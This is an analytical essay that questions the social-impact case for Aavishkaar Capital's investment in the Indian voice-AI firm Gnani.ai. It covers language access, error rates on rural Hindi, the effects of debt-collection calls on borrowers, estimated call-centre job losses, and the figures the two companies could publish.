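Shilpa Maheshwari, Aavishkaar Capital's managing director, told Padmanabhan that Gnani.ai's ability to work in many languages was "a turning point for us". She linked the deal to underserved people and to "True Bharat", using a name for India that often stands for its villages and small towns. In the release carried by StartupTalky, she credited the company with "a clear pathway to meaningful impact" but didn't describe the pathway. Her remarks add up to roughly this argument:

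1. Language keeps many Indians from using services.
2. Gnani.ai's software works in their languages.
3. Companies will use the software to reach them.
4. Aavishkaar's money makes this happen sooner.

### Language as a barrier

*Navana Tech*, a profile by the mobile industry association GSMA, reports that most smartphone apps depend on text, mainly in English. People who cannot read well or who speak other languages find these apps hard to use, and see those that handle money as especially risky. Navana, which a GSMA fund supported, makes software that lets people use apps without reading. A phone call is easier still, because it works on the cheapest handset and needs no app.

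However, GSMA supported a company that was selling a solution to the problem it described. It reported that apps retain urban and rural users at different rates, but rural users also tend to have less money and weaker connections, so language may explain only part of the gap. Service in Bhojpuri does little for a woman whom a bank turns down because her income is too low. Human staff and recorded menus already serve many callers in Indian languages, so the software contributes only what they don't provide, such as an answer at night or in a language that nobody on the shift speaks.

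Voice also has a drawback for people who can't read, because it leaves them nothing to check later. A borrower who can't read the text message confirming that she owes Rs 2,000 on Friday has to remember it, unless the software repeats the amount and lets her call back to hear it again.

### Whether the software understands them

The software handles a dozen Indian languages, but its 22% error rate on rural Hindi suggests that it misunderstands the people Maheshwari has in mind more often than other callers. They may still be better off with poor service in their own dialect than with good service in English, if a person takes over when the software fails.

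### What the paying customers want

Gnani.ai's clients do call people of modest means, mostly in smaller cities and often about loans of around Rs 14,000.

But the paying clients are banks and insurers, which buy the software for their own reasons. Gopalan summed up its results for Padmanabhan as "efficiency and revenue growth". A bank and its customer want the same thing when she reports a stolen card, but not when the bank tries to sell her insurance she doesn't need or saves money by making its human staff hard to reach. A call about a missed payment doesn't bring a service to anyone new, because the borrower already has the loan.

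Aavishkaar's best reply is that cheap calls make small loans worth offering. A lender can't afford many human phone calls on a loan of Rs 14,000, so automation might lead it to accept borrowers it would otherwise reject. That is plausible, but neither Aavishkaar nor Gnani.ai has produced figures showing that clients lent to more people after buying the software. Extra lending can also hurt people who borrow more than they can repay.

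Aavishkaar should understand this risk better than most investors. Its group owns Arohan, a microfinance company, which Rai describes in Arohan's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) as one of the most powerful expressions of the group's beliefs. In February 2026 Aavishkaar Capital led a Rs 60 crore investment in FREED, a debt-relief platform, according to headlines collected by Parsers VC. Aavishkaar has therefore backed a lender, a company whose software calls late borrowers, and a company that helps people in debt. It could use what it learns from FREED's customers to set limits on Gnani.ai's calls, or it could earn a return from all three without doing so.

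### Whether the money made a difference

The argument is weakest on whether Gnani.ai needed Aavishkaar's money. Gopalan considered the company adequately funded, the government was already paying for its training chips, and he had been talking with several funds in February. If one of those funds would have invested the same amount three months later, Aavishkaar contributed three months of faster growth.

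However, no later investor has come forward publicly, so Gnani.ai may have had fewer alternatives than the February talks suggested. As an impact investor, Aavishkaar might also press the company to serve poorer callers where another shareholder wouldn't. With about a twelfth of the shares, it would have to rely mainly on persuasion, unless its contract gives it special rights.

Part of the planned spending was for expansion abroad, which is another problem for the impact case. Better speech models could help callers in Bihar as well, but a sales team in Dubai would help them only indirectly, through the company's profits.

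### A call about a missed payment

A woman in a village who misses a Rs 4,000 instalment on a small loan could get a call from the lender's software in her own dialect. She would understand every word, which she might not with a caller from the city.

The call helps the borrower if she learns something she can use, such as that her payment failed or that the lender would accept half now and the rest after the harvest. If she has already paid, she can say so and have the mistake corrected. She is also better off if the call replaces a visit from a collector who would have shamed her in front of her neighbours.

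The software can harm the borrower by mishearing her offer and recording a promise she didn't make, or by discussing the debt with a relative who shares her phone. Because calls cost only a few paise, lenders are also tempted to ring far more often than a human team could. Hearing a familiar dialect can make her easier to pressure into paying money she doesn't have. And if she gets used to paying when a voice like her neighbour's asks, a fraudster with the same technology will be able to cheat her more easily.

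A borrower might pay Rs 4,000 out of her wages on Friday and avoid a Rs 200 late fee. Or she might borrow the Rs 4,000 that evening from a moneylender at 5% a month, and owe him Rs 200 in interest for every month she can't repay. Her original lender records Rs 4,000 recovered either way, so its records may not show where she got the money.

Karnataka passed a bill against coercion by microfinance lenders in March 2025, and Bihar passed one in 2026, according to ICRA's *NBFC-MFI Sector Outlook*. ICRA, a credit rating agency, sees the bills mainly as a risk to lenders, and notes that late payments in Karnataka have stayed relatively high. The Reserve Bank's new recovery rules will add limits from January 2027. These protections limit the worst conduct, but even a polite call at a permitted hour can lead a borrower to turn to a moneylender.

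If Fund VI is the investor, the borrower may be able to complain to IFC's independent ombudsman, which accepts complaints from people who believe an IFC-financed project has harmed them. To do so, she would have to know that IFC, a World Bank body, owned part of the fund and that the fund owned part of the company whose software had called her.

### Jobs in call centres

Each call that software handles may be one a person would otherwise have been paid to make. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that companies were automating parts of this work but still needed people. The Chinese lender kept human collectors for larger debts, Alibaba had staff supervise its AI agent, and the AI interviewer in the Philippines was used to recruit customer service workers. None of these studies measured employment in Indian call centres, and each describes software older than what lenders can buy in late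 2026.

Gnani.ai's revenue allows a rough estimate for India. Assume that a telephone worker costs an employer Rs 3 lakh a year, including overheads. The wages needed to cover what clients paid Gnani.ai in FY25 are then:

Rs 53.87 crore ÷ Rs 3 lakh = about 1,800 jobs

The call traffic suggests a similar number. About 1.4 million conversations a day, the estimate based on the Chinese lender's answer rate, would total about 10,900 hours at 28 seconds each. Handling them would take about 1,800 people, each spending six hours a day on the phone.

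The job loss could be larger. If all Gnani.ai's clients got the 70% cut in collection costs that it advertises, and its fees were their only remaining collection cost, they would have replaced about 6,000 jobs. The loss could also be much smaller. Lenders make many of these calls only because they are so cheap, and would not have paid people to make them. Some clients will also have moved staff to harder calls instead of laying them off.

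Aavishkaar Group says it has supported 105,000 jobs. To be consistent, it would have to subtract any jobs that its companies' products eliminate elsewhere. IFC's conditions for a different Indian fund rule out "significant retrenchment", meaning large-scale job cuts, according to Early Warning System's *A91 Fund III (IFC-50726)* (2025). Such a condition would normally apply to the companies a fund owns, so Gnani.ai could easily meet it by hiring more engineers and salespeople, even while its clients cut their telephone staff.

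### What Aavishkaar and Gnani.ai could publish

| Figure | Who has the data | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Calls by language and purpose | Gnani.ai | How much of the traffic is service, and how much is sales or debt collection |
| Requests completed, by language and district | Gnani.ai and its clients | Whether rural callers get the same results as city callers |
| Borrowers' new debts and complaints in the three months after a call | Lenders, with a survey | Whether repayment calls help or harm |
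| Telephone staff before and after automation | Clients | How many jobs went, and how many changed |
| A written estimate of what would have happened without the investment | Aavishkaar | Additionality |

Neither company appears to have published any of these figures by early December 2026, and Aavishkaar Group's 2025 impact report predates the deal. Disclosures by other Indian investors give some idea of what is normal. Chiratae Capital Management's *OPIM Annual Disclosure Statement 2025* (2026) describes how the venture firm applies the Impact Principles. Next Bharat Ventures reported in August that its 21 companies had reached about two million people (Entrepreneur India's *Next Bharat Ventures Portfolio Reaches 2 Mn Lives* (2026)).

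The number of people reached would be a poor measure of Gnani.ai's impact. Aavishkaar Group claims a positive effect on more than 140 million underserved people, 54% of them women. It could raise that total by more than half by adding the borrowers behind Gnani.ai's 80 million loan accounts, but some of those borrowers' only contact with the software was a demand for money.

An experiment would be far more informative. A lender could take 10,000 late borrowers and randomly assign half to be called by the software and half by people. Three months later, independent interviewers could ask how each borrower had found the money. If 20% of those called by people had borrowed elsewhere to pay, the experiment would probably be large enough to detect a rise to 22.5% among those called by software. The calls would be a tiny fraction of Gnani.ai's daily traffic. Most of the cost would be the interviews,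 which people would have to conduct in the borrowers' own dialects.
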